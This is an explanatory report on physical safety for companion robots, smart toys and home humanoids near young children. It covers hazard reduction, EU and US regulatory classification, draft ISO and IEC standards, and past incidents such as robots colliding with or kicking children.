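# Physical safety standards for companion robots and smart toys around young children

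## Young children, home robots and the two kinds of safeguard

A companion robot is a robot that people buy for company, play, help or teaching at home. These robots range from small wheeled devices to humanoids, which are shaped roughly like people. A smart toy is a product for play by children under 14 that contains electronics, and often motors, sensors or a network connection. Physical safety standards describe how makers should identify the ways these products could injure someone and reduce the danger. They cover bodily injuries such as bruises, crushed fingers, choking and burns, but not what a talking toy says to a child or what it records.

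Most safety standards for robots began in factories, and most limits on how hard a robot may touch a person come from measurements on adults. Both made sense while robots worked among adults, but they fit badly in a home with a two-year-old. In 2024, when the robotics company 1X showed an early version of its home humanoid, The Robot Report contrasted trained warehouse staff with children and pets at home. Humanoids are still rare, but their number is rising quickly. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) puts worldwide shipments at about 2,500 in 2024 and a projected 82,000 in 2026, for all uses, not only homes.

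A maker can protect a young child (under about six) in two broad ways. It can build a robot that is gentle with anyone who touches it, or it can fit sensors that recognise a child and make the robot behave differently. Much of the design work involves deciding how far to rely on each.

### Three kinds of product

Three hypothetical machines cover most of the range of smart toys and home robots: a motorised talking plush toy, a 3 kg wheeled companion robot and a 30 kg home humanoid. Each resembles a product on sale in late 2026.

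The plush toy is KATA Friends, a furry $699 robot that roams the home and talks using an onboard language model. Its maker, SwitchBot, advertises that it comes to the bedside in the morning and follows people when they stand up. At 400 × 270 × 370 mm, it is bigger than most soft toys. Kolbow-Lehradt's *Smarter cuddle robot SwitchBot Kata walks, blinks, and chats with AI* describes the intended buyers as child and adult fans of cuddly toys.

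The wheeled robot resembles LOVOT 3.0, made by the Japanese company GROOVE X. LOVOT drives up to people and prompts them to pick it up. The LOVOT quick-start guide (2026) gives its specifications and warnings. The humanoid resembles NEO, which 1X sells for household chores and describes on its product page, *NEO*.

| Product | Mass | Top speed | Maker's advice on children |
|---|---|---|---|
| KATA Friends (SwitchBot) | none on product page | none on product page | none on product page |
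| LOVOT 3.0 (LOVOT) | about 4.6 kg | about 2 km/h (0.6 m/s) | use out of infants' reach; small children only with an adult who knows the product |
| NEO (1X) | 66 lb (30 kg) | walking 1.4 m/s, running 6.2 m/s, hands 8.0 m/s | none on product page |

None of these pages names a minimum age in years.

A moving body's kinetic energy, half its mass times the square of its speed, is a rough guide to how hard it can hit. LOVOT at full speed carries about 0.7 joules. NEO carries about 29 joules at a walk and about 575 at a full run, some 800 times as much as LOVOT. Because energy rises with the square of speed, weight alone is a poor guide. Toyota's Human Support Robot, a research machine for homes, is heavier than NEO at 37 kg, but *Development of Human Support Robot as the research platform* lists a maximum velocity of 0.8 km/h, which gives it under one joule. Kinetic energy doesn't account for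 squeezing, and a light, slow machine can still trap a finger.

### How a young child differs from the expected user

Machine designers usually have in mind an adult about 1.7 m tall who knows roughly what the machine does and pulls a hand away when something starts to close on it. A typical two-year-old is about 87 cm tall and weighs around 12 kg.

A robot that would bump an adult's shin would hit a small child in the chest or face. LOVOT stands about 45 cm tall when it drives, close to the head height of a one-year-old sitting on the floor. NEO is 5'6" (168 cm) tall, and if its arms have human proportions, its hands hang some 65 to 80 cm above the ground, level with a toddler's face. NEO also weighs two and a half times as much as a two-year-old, and a push that makes an adult take one step back can knock a toddler over. Small children's fingers also fit into gaps that are too narrow for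 an adult's.

Young children put things in their mouths, so any part that comes loose is a choking hazard. They also climb on things, and the robot-vacuum maker Vorwerk has a support page titled *What happens if my child or pet sits on the robot vacuum*. They can approach suddenly, too. The British health service's advice to parents, *Staying safe around pets*, describes children who run about, shout, and love to hug and kiss animals, and gives this behaviour as the reason dogs and cats bite children more than other age groups. A robot does not bite out of fright, but a child's face can come close to it just as fast and from an unexpected direction.

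### The order of risk reduction

ISO 12100, the general international standard on machine safety, defines the basic terms. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a closing joint, a hot battery or a 30 kg body that can topple. Risk combines the severity of the possible harm with its probability. The probability depends on how much time people spend near the hazard, how likely the dangerous event is, and whether they can avoid or limit the harm. All three factors make harm more likely for a toddler, who may play beside the robot for hours, sets off dangerous events by grabbing at it, and does not get out of the way.

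The standard puts three remedies in a fixed order. The first is inherently safe design, which removes the hazard or reduces its energy, for example through a lighter arm or a joint with no gap. Where risk remains, the designer adds guards and protective devices, such as a cover or a sensor that stops a motor. The last is information for use (labels, warnings and the manual), which addresses any risk still left. A designer may not use a warning where a design change would work. ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), the safety standard for personal care robots, lists the same remedies in the same order. It covers robots for users "irrespective of age or capability" but excludes robot toys.

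Protective devices that work through the robot's control system perform safety functions, which are functions whose failure would immediately increase the risk of injury. One example is stopping the wheels when something presses the bumper. A safety function's performance level (PL) is a grade from a to e for how reliably it must work. ISO 13849-1 ties each grade to a rate of dangerous failures per hour. PL a requires fewer than one in ten thousand hours, and PL d fewer than one in a million hours, which is about 114 years of continuous running. These rates mainly reflect faults such as a broken wire or a stuck relay. A camera can work perfectly while its software mistakes a crouching child for a cushion, so a good PL for the electronics is not evidence that the robot can correctly identify what is in front of it.

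Information for use does little to protect a toddler, who cannot read it and will not remember it. Vorwerk says that children and pets should not stand or sit on its robot and that owners should keep them away from it. The LOVOT guide tells owners to use the robot where infants cannot reach it, because it can trap their hands and they can swallow loose parts, but the robot drives around the floor by itself. The guide also warns people not to touch the wheels while they fold in or out. According to the LOVOT handbook (2025), the robot folds its wheels in and raises its arms to signal that someone should lift it, so the pinch hazard occurs just when the robot is prompting people to touch it.

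The sales material is less strict. LOVOT's *Frequently asked questions before purchase* says that the robot can live with small children, that families often report the two playing together like siblings, and that parents of infants should read further advice. This answer is consistent with the warning only if an adult stays close by.

Warnings do reach that adult, and a parent who shuts a door lowers the risk, but only for as long as the parent pays attention. Some second-step devices have the same weakness. LOVOT's emergency stop works by pulling the sensor horn out of its head. That works well for an owner who has read the handbook and is standing next to the robot, but a child with a trapped finger is unlikely to think of it.

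### Safeguards with and without recognition

A comprehension-free safeguard protects people without the machine recognising who or what is near it. Examples include low mass, a soft shell, a force limit and a gap too small for a finger. NEO has several of these safeguards. 1X wraps the hardware in a deformable polymer lattice and covers the joints, which it says leaves no pinch points on the surface. The company's page also lists a head injury criterion (HIC) below 250, a score that engineers calculate from the acceleration of a struck head. The page omits the speed of the blow and the size of the head, both of which matter for a toddler.

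Simple sensing also belongs on this side. A bumper switch or a light beam reacts to any contact or obstacle without classifying it, so it responds to a child as it would to a chair leg. Simple sensors do fail, but a failure that stops the robot is the right kind when a child is nearby. For example, LOVOT's obstacle sensors can misread a glossy floor, which may leave the robot unable to move, according to the handbook.

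Child detection uses cameras, radar or other sensors, with software that decides whether a child is present, so that the robot can change its behaviour. Its advantage is that it does not limit the robot when no child is there. A humanoid with permanently weak arms cannot help with a heavy laundry basket, but one that detects children could be strong in an empty room and gentle beside a toddler. The drawback is that safety then depends entirely on the software's decision. Missing a child is a worse error than a false alarm, which only wastes some time, because it leaves the robot at full strength next to the child.

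One of the two customer reviews on SwitchBot's page gives a small hint of how well recognition works in real homes. The reviewer reported that after 20 days, KATA Friends had never recognised her as the same person and had recognised her children about three times. This is one buyer's experience, and telling one face from another is a different task from telling a child from an adult. But homes are untidy places for cameras, and a product can evidently go on sale with recognition that its owner finds unreliable.

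Researchers are working on both kinds of safeguard. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025. On physical safety, the recent ones emphasised collision avoidance using several kinds of sensor, mechanisms that give way on contact, and control that copes with hardware faults and falls. Most collision avoidance of this kind is designed to avoid hitting people in general, which is less demanding than detecting children specifically.

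### Limits in hardware and limits in software

Safeguards that don't require a child's understanding can still differ in whether they depend on software. A weak motor limits how hard a robot can push, whatever its program commands. A software speed cap that applies to everyone also works without the child understanding it, but only while the code runs correctly, and an update can change it.

GROOVE X treats a physical barrier as a more reliable safeguard than a software boundary for its LOVOT robot. Owners can mark a no-go area in the LOVOT app, which the handbook says makes the robot less likely to approach the place. To keep the robot out more reliably, the handbook advises putting up a barrier or step at least 4.5 cm high. This works without software because the robot's wheels can't climb that high, but the quick-start guide tells owners to fix the barrier firmly so that the robot doesn't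 push it over.

The distinction matters more for NEO. 1X says the robot can run at 6.2 m/s and lift 154 lb (70 kg), so a promise that it would only walk near children would depend on its software. The robot has about twenty times as much kinetic energy when running as when walking, and a fault or a bad command could make it run. Engineers can make a software limit very dependable, with separate electronics and a high performance level, but they have to do that work and prove that the limit is dependable, which would be unnecessary if the motors were too weak for the robot to run.

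### What a learned controller changes

A learned controller is control software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than rules written by engineers. With written rules, a designer can list the robot's motions in advance, including where the hand goes and how fast, and check each one for hazards. The list is short for a factory arm that repeats the same weld. A learned controller produces motions that nobody specified, so a designer cannot list them all in advance.

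Both of the larger products have moved toward learned behavior. LOVOT's product page says that machine learning generates the robot's movements in real time, rather than playing back programmed ones. The FAQ advertises that even the engineers "cannot easily predict all of its reactions". NEO uses a model called Redwood AI to learn and repeat tasks, and 1X's *NEO* page promises new capabilities with continued use. LOVOT installs software updates automatically while it charges at night. A robot assessed for safety at the time of sale may therefore behave differently a year later.

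Sometimes a person controls the robot. 1X describes NEO as autonomous by default, but a company "Expert" can guide it remotely through chores it does not know, and owners can control it themselves with a VR device. Fortune (2025), however, reported that NEO did none of its tasks autonomously in a test with a Wall Street Journal reporter, and *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), in the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра, still described the $20,000 robot as working under an operator in a VR headset. Who controls the robot may not matter much for a young child's safety, because a remote operator can also overlook a toddler and a soft shell works the same in either case.

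Reliability is the other difficulty. Rachman and colleagues point out that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time makes 100 mistakes a day. That is about four an hour, whereas PL d allows fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours. The two figures measure different things, since most wrong movements hurt nobody, but the gap is far too large for a designer to treat the learned controller as its own safety function.

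A designer can still list the body's physical limits, including its top speed, greatest force and narrowest gap. The hazard analysis then starts from the worst motion within those limits, whether or not anyone expects the controller to produce it. That motion may be harmless in a plush toy with weak motors, but in a humanoid like NEO it is a hand moving at 8 m/s at the height of a toddler's face.

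## Working out which rules apply to a product

Toys, machinery, household appliances and service robots each have their own rules, and a furry robot that drives around a living room has something in common with all four. Before testing the robot, its maker therefore has to determine whether it is intended for play by children under 14, and then whether it is machinery, a household appliance or a service robot. The question about play comes first because EU machinery law largely does not apply to toys, and the main standard for service robots excludes them.

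### Laws and standards

A law binds everyone who sells the product. A standard is a technical document written by a committee of experts, and it is voluntary unless a law makes it compulsory.

EU product laws set broad goals, such as reducing the risk that a toy traps a child's fingers, and leave the measurements and test methods to voluntary standards. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the European Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal. A product that complies with one has a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A maker can show safety in another way, but must then make the full case itself.

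For toys, the available standards also determine who checks the product. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2509* (2025), known as the Toy Safety Regulation, a maker can check its own toy if it has applied harmonised standards that cover every relevant safety requirement. If no such standards exist, or the maker has applied them only in part, the toy's design must be examined by a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has authorised to assess products. A maker therefore cannot check its own toy robot if the robot has a hazard that no toy standard covers.

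Buyers cannot tell from the CE mark which route a maker took, because all toys carry it. The European Commission describes the mark as the manufacturer's declaration that the toy meets the safety requirements.

### Is it a toy?

The Toy Safety Regulation covers products designed or intended for children under 14 to play with. A product counts as intended for play if a parent or supervisor can reasonably assume so from its functions, dimensions and characteristics, even if the maker describes it differently. A robot that plays hide-and-seek can still be a toy if it also works as a home camera, because a second purpose does not exempt a product.

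The maker of a companion robot might try to claim one of several exclusions from the toy rules. Collectors' products are not toys if they carry a visible notice that they are for collectors aged 14 and over. The law's examples include detailed scale models and decorative dolls, so a "14+" sticker would be a weak defence for a cuddly robot that follows children around. Computers and game consoles are also excluded, unless the maker designed them specifically for children and they have play value of their own.

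If a product is classified as a toy, the maker must design it so that it doesn't present a risk when a child uses it as intended or in a way that is foreseeable given how children behave. If the toy is for children under 36 months, the maker must also take their abilities into account. Authorities can act against a toy that meets every specific requirement but still endangers children, which matters for new kinds of products whose hazards those requirements may not cover.

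The Regulation entered into force on 1 January 2026, but most of it applies only from 1 August 2030. The provisions on notified bodies, penalties and the Commission's powers to amend the technical rules already apply. Until August 2030, the older Toy Safety Directive, 2009/48/EC, governs toys, and its definition of a toy is essentially the same. Toys that lawfully reach the EU market before the changeover can stay on sale, and examination certificates under the Directive remain valid until 1 February 2031 at the latest. The Directive may cover a smart toy designed in 2027 for as long as it is sold, but a model still in production in late 2030 will have to meet the new rules.

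The Regulation also allows the Commission to rule on whether a particular product or category is a toy. Such a ruling could settle the status of companion robots, but it is unlikely to come soon. The article granting this power is not among those that apply early, and a ruling that something is a toy normally applies no sooner than 18 months after it enters into force. Makers of borderline robots will probably have to judge for themselves whether their products are toys into the 2030s.

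The main technical standards for a motorised toy are EN 71-1, which covers mechanical hazards, and EN IEC 62115, which covers electric toys. CEN-CENELEC's *50 Years of CENELEC/TC 61 Keeping Household Appliances Safe* (2026) describes one European committee that handles both electric toys and about 136 kinds of appliance. The committee's draft amendment to the electric toy standard, CENELEC's *Electric Toys — Safety* (2026), is out for comment and would change the standard's scope and construction requirements.

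### Is it machinery or a household appliance?

EU law defines machinery so broadly that almost anything with a motor qualifies. The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), defines a machine as a set of linked parts, at least one of which moves, joined for a specific application and with a drive system other than direct human or animal effort. An assembly that lacks only its application software still counts, so a humanoid that downloads most of its skills after delivery is machinery from the start.

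The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces Directive 2006/42/EC. Its exclusions do not include toys, but more specific EU laws take precedence for the risks they cover. In practice, toy law governs the mechanical safety of a motorised toy.

The exclusions cover household appliances and audio, video and information technology equipment, but only where the product falls under one of two other laws. The Low Voltage Directive covers electrical equipment from 50 volts AC or 75 volts DC, which leaves out most battery-powered robots. The Radio Equipment Directive has no lower voltage limit and covers nearly everything with Wi-Fi or Bluetooth.

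The reference to radio equipment is new. The Directive that applies until January 2027 excludes household appliances only where they fall under low-voltage law. A battery-powered household robot with Wi-Fi may therefore count as machinery if it goes on sale in December 2026 but not if it goes on sale in February 2027.

Much then depends on what counts as a household appliance, which the Machinery Regulation does not define. The Commission's guide to the older Directive uses the term for equipment that does housekeeping, such as washing, cleaning, heating, cooling and cooking. Oddly, this reading makes a 30 kg humanoid that does the laundry more likely to fall outside machinery law than a 3 kg companion robot that does no chores.

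If a robot falls outside machinery law, the Radio Equipment Directive still requires its maker to protect people's health and safety, including from mechanical dangers. But the directive states this requirement in general terms, whereas the Machinery Regulation has a long annex of requirements on moving parts, control systems and stability. Authorities may well resist classing a walking robot with arms as a household appliance, but the regulation's wording leaves room for that argument.

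Most makers of machinery assess their own products, but products in the higher-risk categories listed in Part A of the Regulation's Annex I must be assessed by a notified body. The list includes some safety functions that rely on machine learning. The Commission can add a category that presents a serious inherent risk if, for instance, harmonised standards are lacking or the methods for assessing a new technology are uncertain. Home humanoids are not listed as a category, but they seem plausible candidates.

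Research machinery is also excluded, but only if it is specially designed for temporary use in laboratories. A company that places prototypes with families for a trial cannot rely on this exclusion.

The General Product Safety Regulation, 2023/988, has applied to consumer products since December 2024 and covers risks that more specific laws do not. Makers must consider vulnerable users such as children, and whether a product's appearance is likely to attract children even if it was not designed for them. Many companion robots fit that description. These duties are general, and the regulation sets no force limits or test methods.

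### Is it a service robot?

ISO 13482 is the main international safety standard for robots that help people outside factories and hospitals. The published edition, ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), covers mobile servant robots (which do tasks such as fetching and carrying), physical assistant robots (which support a person's movements) and person carriers. It excludes robot toys, medical, industrial and military robots, and robots that fly, travel in water or move faster than 20 km/h.

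The speed limit can matter even for a home robot. 1X gives NEO's running speed as 6.2 m/s (about 22 km/h), which is too fast for the standard to cover. A maker in this position would have to reliably cap the speed below 5.6 m/s before it could claim compliance.

The remit of ISO's robotics committee is robotics "excluding toys and military applications", so the committee cannot set rules for robot toys in any of its documents.

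ISO began revising the standard in November 2021, according to DIN's *Robotics* (2024), a project page from the German standards body. The proposal, which the British standards body published as BSI's *Robotics*, gives two main reasons for the revision. In 2014 few service robots were in use, so the committee had little experience with them and paid too little attention to the hazards of particular types. The requirements also did not fully reflect which robot parts were available to buy. Fixing this second problem could make children safer, because makers are more likely to follow requirements they can meet, but it could also make them less safe if the committee weakens the requirements to make them realistic.

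The draft second edition, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), is broader in some respects and narrower in others:

| | 2014 edition | 2024 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Robots covered | personal care robots | stationary, mobile and wearable service robots, for personal or professional use |
| Carrying people | covers person carriers | sets no requirements |
| Robot toys | excluded | excluded |
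| Robots faster than 20 km/h | excluded | excluded |
| Cleaning and mowing robots | no specific exclusion | excluded where IEC standards cover them |
| New subjects | – | cybersecurity, data protection and use of lifts |

The draft also applies to a robot with several intended uses if one of them falls within its scope. It would therefore cover a humanoid that vacuums the floor but also fetches and carries objects.

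A footnote in the draft covers two older standards that the draft relies on, one about how fast people approach a machine and the other about body dimensions. A maker that uses their figures must consider whether they suit the robot's intended users, "especially for elderly people and children". The footnote is a caution about adult data, but it includes no figures for children.

National bodies voted on the draft between August and November 2024, and ISO registered the final text for approval on 24 July 2025. One catalogue entry for the European version, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), listed a publication date of 22 March 2026, but that date passed without publication. In June 2026 ISO still listed the final draft as in the approval phase and due to replace the 2014 edition. A maker should check ISO's catalogue before choosing an edition, because a draft gives no presumption of conformity. The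 2024 draft has annexes linking its clauses to both the old and the new EU machinery laws, so it is evidently meant to become a harmonised standard. Even then, the presumption would apply only to machinery law, so it would be of little use to a maker that had argued that its robot was a household appliance and therefore outside that law.

Other ISO projects leave a gap for legged robots in homes. A humanoid that loses power can fall over, so switching it off is not always safe. ISO's working group on robots that must balance actively covers only industrial machines, according to ISO's list of groups. An ISO committee draft on mobile robots also excludes household use and refers readers to ISO 13482. A planned common standard for industrial and service robots, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, would cover service robots for people of any age or ability, but in April 2026 it was only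 a working draft. China's regulators, by contrast, have written standards specifically for humanoids. They approved the country's first six in October 2026, according to Sina Finance's *首批人形机器人领域国家标准发布* (2026).

### The draft standard for household robots

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes the international standards for household appliances, is preparing its own robot standard, IEC 63682. BSI proposed the standard in *Particular requirements for robots*, observing that manufacturers were turning ordinary appliances into autonomous ones. BSI excluded robots covered by ISO 13482 and said the work would not overlap with that of ISO's robotics committee.

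The current text is a committee draft for vote, on which national committees vote and send technical comments. VDE's *Robots for household and similar use* (2026), the German edition, covers indoor robots, including battery-powered ones, with rated voltages of up to 250 volts for single-phase appliances and 480 volts for others. The British edition, BSI's *BS EN IEC 63682 Robots for household and similar use* (2026), came out in January 2026, and the German comment period closed on 15 July. Until the IEC publishes a final version, a maker can use the draft for ideas but cannot claim compliance with a finished standard.

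Despite the proposal's assurance, both standards could easily apply to the same robot. The ISO draft excludes cleaning and mowing robots that IEC standards cover, but it doesn't exclude robots covered by IEC 63682. For example, a mobile robot that carries laundry indoors is both a personal service robot and an application of robotic technology to household work. The two committees have a formal liaison that gives each access to the other's documents, so they may yet separate the standards' scopes more clearly.

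For small children, the more important question is what the IEC draft means by hazards "encountered by all persons". The phrase resembles the scope of IEC 60335-1, the general appliance standard, which does not generally take account of children playing with the appliance. That exclusion is defensible for a kettle, but it would leave out the main risk of a robot that invites children to play. Anyone who relies on IEC 63682 should therefore check how the final version treats play.

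A standard with a similar title may not cover safety. IEC's *Performance evaluation methods of robots for household and similar use* (2025) gives methods for measuring how well wheeled household robots work. It contains no safety requirements, so a robot can do well in its tests without being safe near a child.

### The position in the United States

American law has fewer categories. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), a federal agency, oversees most consumer products, including toys, appliances and home robots, but does not approve them before sale.

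In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008 made ASTM F963, a previously voluntary standard for toys for children under 14, mandatory. The 2023 edition became binding in April 2024. A separate rule applies to children's products, meaning those designed or intended primarily for children aged 12 or younger. A laboratory accepted by the Consumer Product Safety Commission must test these products, and the maker or importer must certify that they comply.

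The American rule on laboratory tests covers only products intended primarily for children, so it is narrower than the European definition of a toy. To decide whether a product meets that test, the CPSC considers the maker's stated purpose, the packaging and advertising, whether consumers commonly see the product as being for children, and its own age guidelines. A robot for the whole family could count as a toy in the EU because children play with it, but fall outside the American testing rule because it is intended equally for adults.

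No mandatory federal standard specifically covers home robots that are not toys. Companies must report to the CPSC within 24 hours if they learn of a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or of an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. The agency can negotiate a recall or order one after a hearing. It can also write a mandatory standard, but only if a voluntary one would not reduce the risk adequately or too few companies would follow it. The agency mostly uses these powers after a product has reached homes.

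UL 3300 is the closest American counterpart to ISO 13482. It covers service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots, categories that fit companion robots better than the European ones do. Compliance is voluntary, though a retailer can require it before stocking the product.

### Classifying the three example products

The plush toy is the easiest to place and the wheeled companion the hardest.

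| Product | EU law | Most relevant standards | US position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorised talking plush toy | toy law | EN 71-1 and EN IEC 62115 | ASTM F963; laboratory tests if primarily for children of 12 or under |
| 3 kg wheeled companion robot | toy law or machinery law, depending on its features and marketing | toy standards or ISO 13482 | general consumer product unless aimed mainly at children; UL 3300 voluntary |
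| 30 kg home humanoid | machinery law, unless it counts as a household appliance | ISO 13482 up to 20 km/h; IEC 63682 once finished | general consumer product; UL 3300 voluntary |

A soft, furry robot that children can cuddle and chase is a toy under almost any reading of the European test. SwitchBot's KATA Friends would still count as a toy despite its high price and appeal to adults. Its status is less certain in the United States because adults buy it.

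The humanoid is plainly not a toy, but no finished standard fits it well. In an interview in Robotics Center's *Home robot safety is all about relationships* (2026), Jae-Seong Lee argues that no current standard fully turns what engineers know about the hazards into enforceable rules for autonomous robots at home. Factory designers can usually limit the task, the space and the people present, whereas Lee treats children, visitors, pets and clutter as normal conditions in a home. The criticism is fair when applied to the standards, which are voluntary, unfinished or written for other machines. It would overstate the gap in the law, because a maker that sells a dangerous humanoid in the EU breaks a binding duty whether or not a suitable standard exists.

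A robot like LOVOT could fall under several sets of rules. Its maker sells it as a companion and warns against use near infants, but a parent who reads the sales material about children playing with it could reasonably assume that play is one of its purposes. If so, it is a toy in the EU, regardless of how it is labelled. If not, it is probably machinery rather than a household appliance, because it does no housework, and ISO 13482 is the natural standard to apply. The company could also try to present it as information technology equipment, but that is hard to justify for a robot with wheels and moving arms.

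The choice between toy law and the service-robot standard affects which safeguards count. Under toy law the child is the user, so the maker has to assume that a child is present, and software that detects one does little to show that the robot is safe. The robot's body has to be safe to touch, pull and chew. Under the service-robot standard, the maker assesses the risks itself and can rely partly on sensors and control functions if they are dependable enough. This standard suits robots that drive themselves around much better, but it makes it easier to leave a hazard in the hardware and rely on software to manage it.

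A cautious maker of a borderline robot would therefore use both sets of rules, applying toy requirements to everything a child can reach and ISO 13482 to motion and control. Neither EU law nor the standards prevent this. It costs more than choosing one category and can reveal conflicts, such as a guard that keeps fingers out of a wheel but adds a small part that a child can pull off. But the maker would find those conflicts during testing, and would face less risk if an authority later disagreed about whether the robot was a toy.

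## Building the hazard list from incident records

Whichever rules apply, a maker has to list what could go wrong before it can choose safeguards. Past accidents are a good place to start because they include events a designer might not imagine. To turn an accident into a hazard for the list, the maker has to break it into parts that could recur elsewhere: what supplied the energy, how it reached the child, which part of the body it hit, and what should have stopped it. Otherwise, a company whose robots never kick could easily dismiss a headline about a robot kicking a boy at an amusement park.

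Six cases from 2016 to 2026 show how to build a hazard list from incident records. The accidents injured four children and two adults, and all six happened in public places.

### The K5 and the toddler

In July 2016 a security robot called the K5 collided with a 16-month-old boy at the Stanford Shopping Center in Palo Alto, California. The K5 is 1.5 m tall and weighs 136 kg, more than eleven times as much as a typical two-year-old. The boy's right foot swelled but did not break.

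The toddler's mother and the robot's maker, Knightscope, disagree about what happened. The mother told a local television station that the robot hit her son's head, that he fell face down, and that it "did not stop and it kept moving forward" over his foot (Farber, 2016, *300 Pound Security Robot Reportedly Runs Over Toddler at California Mall*). Knightscope said that the boy ran towards the robot, which veered left to avoid him, and that he then ran backwards into its front quarter, at which point the robot stopped and the boy fell (BBC, 2016, *Robot runs over toddler in shopping centre*).

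Knightscope also reported that the sensors gave no vibration alert and the motors did not fault as they would on meeting an obstacle. These readings are consistent with the boy only brushing against the robot, but also with the mother's account, if a toddler's foot is too small and soft to trigger either signal. In that case, the robot could detect contact with a wall but not with a small child. Driving a K5 over a dummy foot would help settle the question.

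A maker can add hazards from both accounts to its list without deciding which account is right. The mother's account describes a heavy base that keeps rolling after it touches someone. In Knightscope's account, the robot detected the child and steered away, but the child changed direction, as toddlers often do, and they collided.

The mother said a security guard told her that the same robot had hurt another child days earlier. Daily Dot's *Security robot injures 16-month-old child at California mall* (2016) reported Knightscope's statement that her child's injury was the first incident of its kind. The guard's remark is second-hand, so it shouldn't be counted as a case, but it is a reason to ask for the shopping centre's records.

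### Little Chubby and the glass wall

Little Chubby is closer to a companion robot. Its Beijing developer, Evolver, sold the three-foot-tall machine to families as a tutor and playmate for children aged 4 to 12. At a Shenzhen technology fair in November 2016, one smashed a glass wall, and the broken glass cut a man's ankle, which needed stitches. The Daily Mail's *Tech-fair visitor is injured after a robot designed to teach CHILDREN* (2016) gives the most detail about the accident but omits the robot's mass.

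A witness wrote that the robot had acted without any human command, and What's on Weibo's *Chinese Robot Smashes Booth and Injures Man at Shenzhen Hi-Tech Fair* (2016) called it the first robot "attack" on a person in China. Evolver said that an employee had pressed the wrong button while the robot's automatic obstacle avoidance was off. The robot then drove for as long as 10 seconds before it hit the glass. The published account is inconsistent about whether the mistaken command made the robot reverse or speed forward.

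Several things had to go wrong together, and each belongs on the list separately. One press of a button could start a long movement. A button that the operator has to hold down would have stopped the robot when the employee let go. The robot could also drive fast enough to break glass even when its obstacle avoidance was off. Finally, the broken glass injured the man without the robot touching him. A maker that considers only contact between robot and child would miss this hazard. At home, the robot might hit a glass door or knock a mug of hot tea off a low table.

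Evolver had sold more than 3,000 of these robots in about two months. A commenter on the Chinese social network Weibo asked what would happen if a family member pressed the wrong button. A hazard analysis should address that question.

### Humanoids at public shows

The most serious injury in the six cases happened on 12 November 2025, when a humanoid robot kicked a five-year-old girl in the face during a kindergarten class visit to the science museum in Xiangyang, Hubei province, China. She needed three stitches and lost four milk teeth, two of them during later treatment because the blow had damaged her gums. By August 2026 she had received five laser treatments for the scar, and doctors could not yet say whether her adult teeth would grow normally.

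These details come from 紫牛新闻's *5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report that gives both sides. The girl's mother, who studied the museum's surveillance video, says the robot approached the children under staff control, took two more steps and spun with a leg raised while her daughter stood still. A museum manager said the operator had misjudged the safe distance and operated the robot wrongly, and that the robot was in a training phase rather than giving a scheduled show. The operator worked for Anda Chuangzhan, which runs the museum under contract and told the newspaper to rely on the museum's account of the cause.

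Unitree made the robot that kicked a five-year-old girl and knocked out four of her teeth, as the operating company confirmed to the Chinese news magazine 中国新闻周刊 for its report *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026). The family asked several times for the operating log and the operator's training records, but had received neither by late August. A Taiwanese report from a few days later, 三立新聞網's *5歲女童遭機器人「爆頭迴旋踢」！噴血慘斷4顆牙 官方證實：宇樹機器人* (2026), says that the operator had reached a settlement with the family. Neither report names the model, gives its mass or says what the robot's sensors did.

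On 21 March 2026, a humanoid robot hit a boy in the face with an outstretched arm during a dance in Shaanxi province. NDTV (2026) reported that the robot was probably a G1, a Unitree model weighing about 35 kg, and that it kept dancing while handlers pulled it away. The report doesn't include the boy's age or how badly he was hurt. The robot was dancing inside a cordoned-off area, so the cordon was evidently too close to it.

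The third child was a boy watching a martial arts show at an amusement park in Urumqi, Xinjiang, on 1 June 2026. A robot's spinning kick hit him in the abdomen. The AI Incident Database's *Humanoid Robot Identified as Likely Unitree G1 Reportedly Kicked Boy* records that nobody had established the cause of the kick and that his mother said he was not seriously harmed. Johnson (2026), in *You have to see this! Child kicked by robot at amusement park*, describes video of the boy doubling over while the robot steps back and stands still. The parents said that staff were controlling the robot, according to *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026) from RT en Español, a Russian state outlet. This is plausible, since TechRadar's *I just watched a robot kick a child and I'm over it* notes that such machines usually combine remote control with stored moves.

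Lim (2026) reports in *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* that the boy was of kindergarten age and that the G1 kicks with a force of about 100 newtons. A maker shouldn't copy that figure into a risk assessment, because it is the weight of a 10 kg object at rest, while the force of a blow depends on the speed and mass of the moving leg and on how much both bodies give. The figure also looks low. XJTLU's *宇树G1教育机器人*, a university's equipment listing, gives the knee of one G1 version a maximum torque of 90 newton-metres. If the lower leg is about 0.3 m long, half the listed length of the whole leg, the knee motor alone could push with about 300 newtons at the foot, not counting any momentum from the spin.

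At another show, in a Chengdu shopping centre in February 2026, a humanoid robot about 1.6 m tall left its planned path and knocked over an elderly spectator, who was bruised. 中国新闻周刊 also describes this case and says there was no physical barrier around the performance.

The magazine also interviewed an amusement park manager, under the pseudonym Huang Nan, who said that anyone who can afford a robot can put on shows. His park bans large, fast movements while robots interact with children, has an operator and a safety attendant at every performance, and clears the crowd before big moves. But he said the industry has no common standard and such precautions depend entirely on each operator's goodwill.

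Adults were close by in these cases as well. Teachers had brought the girl to the museum, and adults stood among the children in the Urumqi video. A manual's instruction that small children use a robot only with an adult present may therefore not be enough to prevent similar incidents.

### Checking automated incident entries

Makers can find accidents through automated collections such as the OECD's AI incident monitor. Software writes the monitor's summaries, and their explanations can include claims that are not in the news reports.

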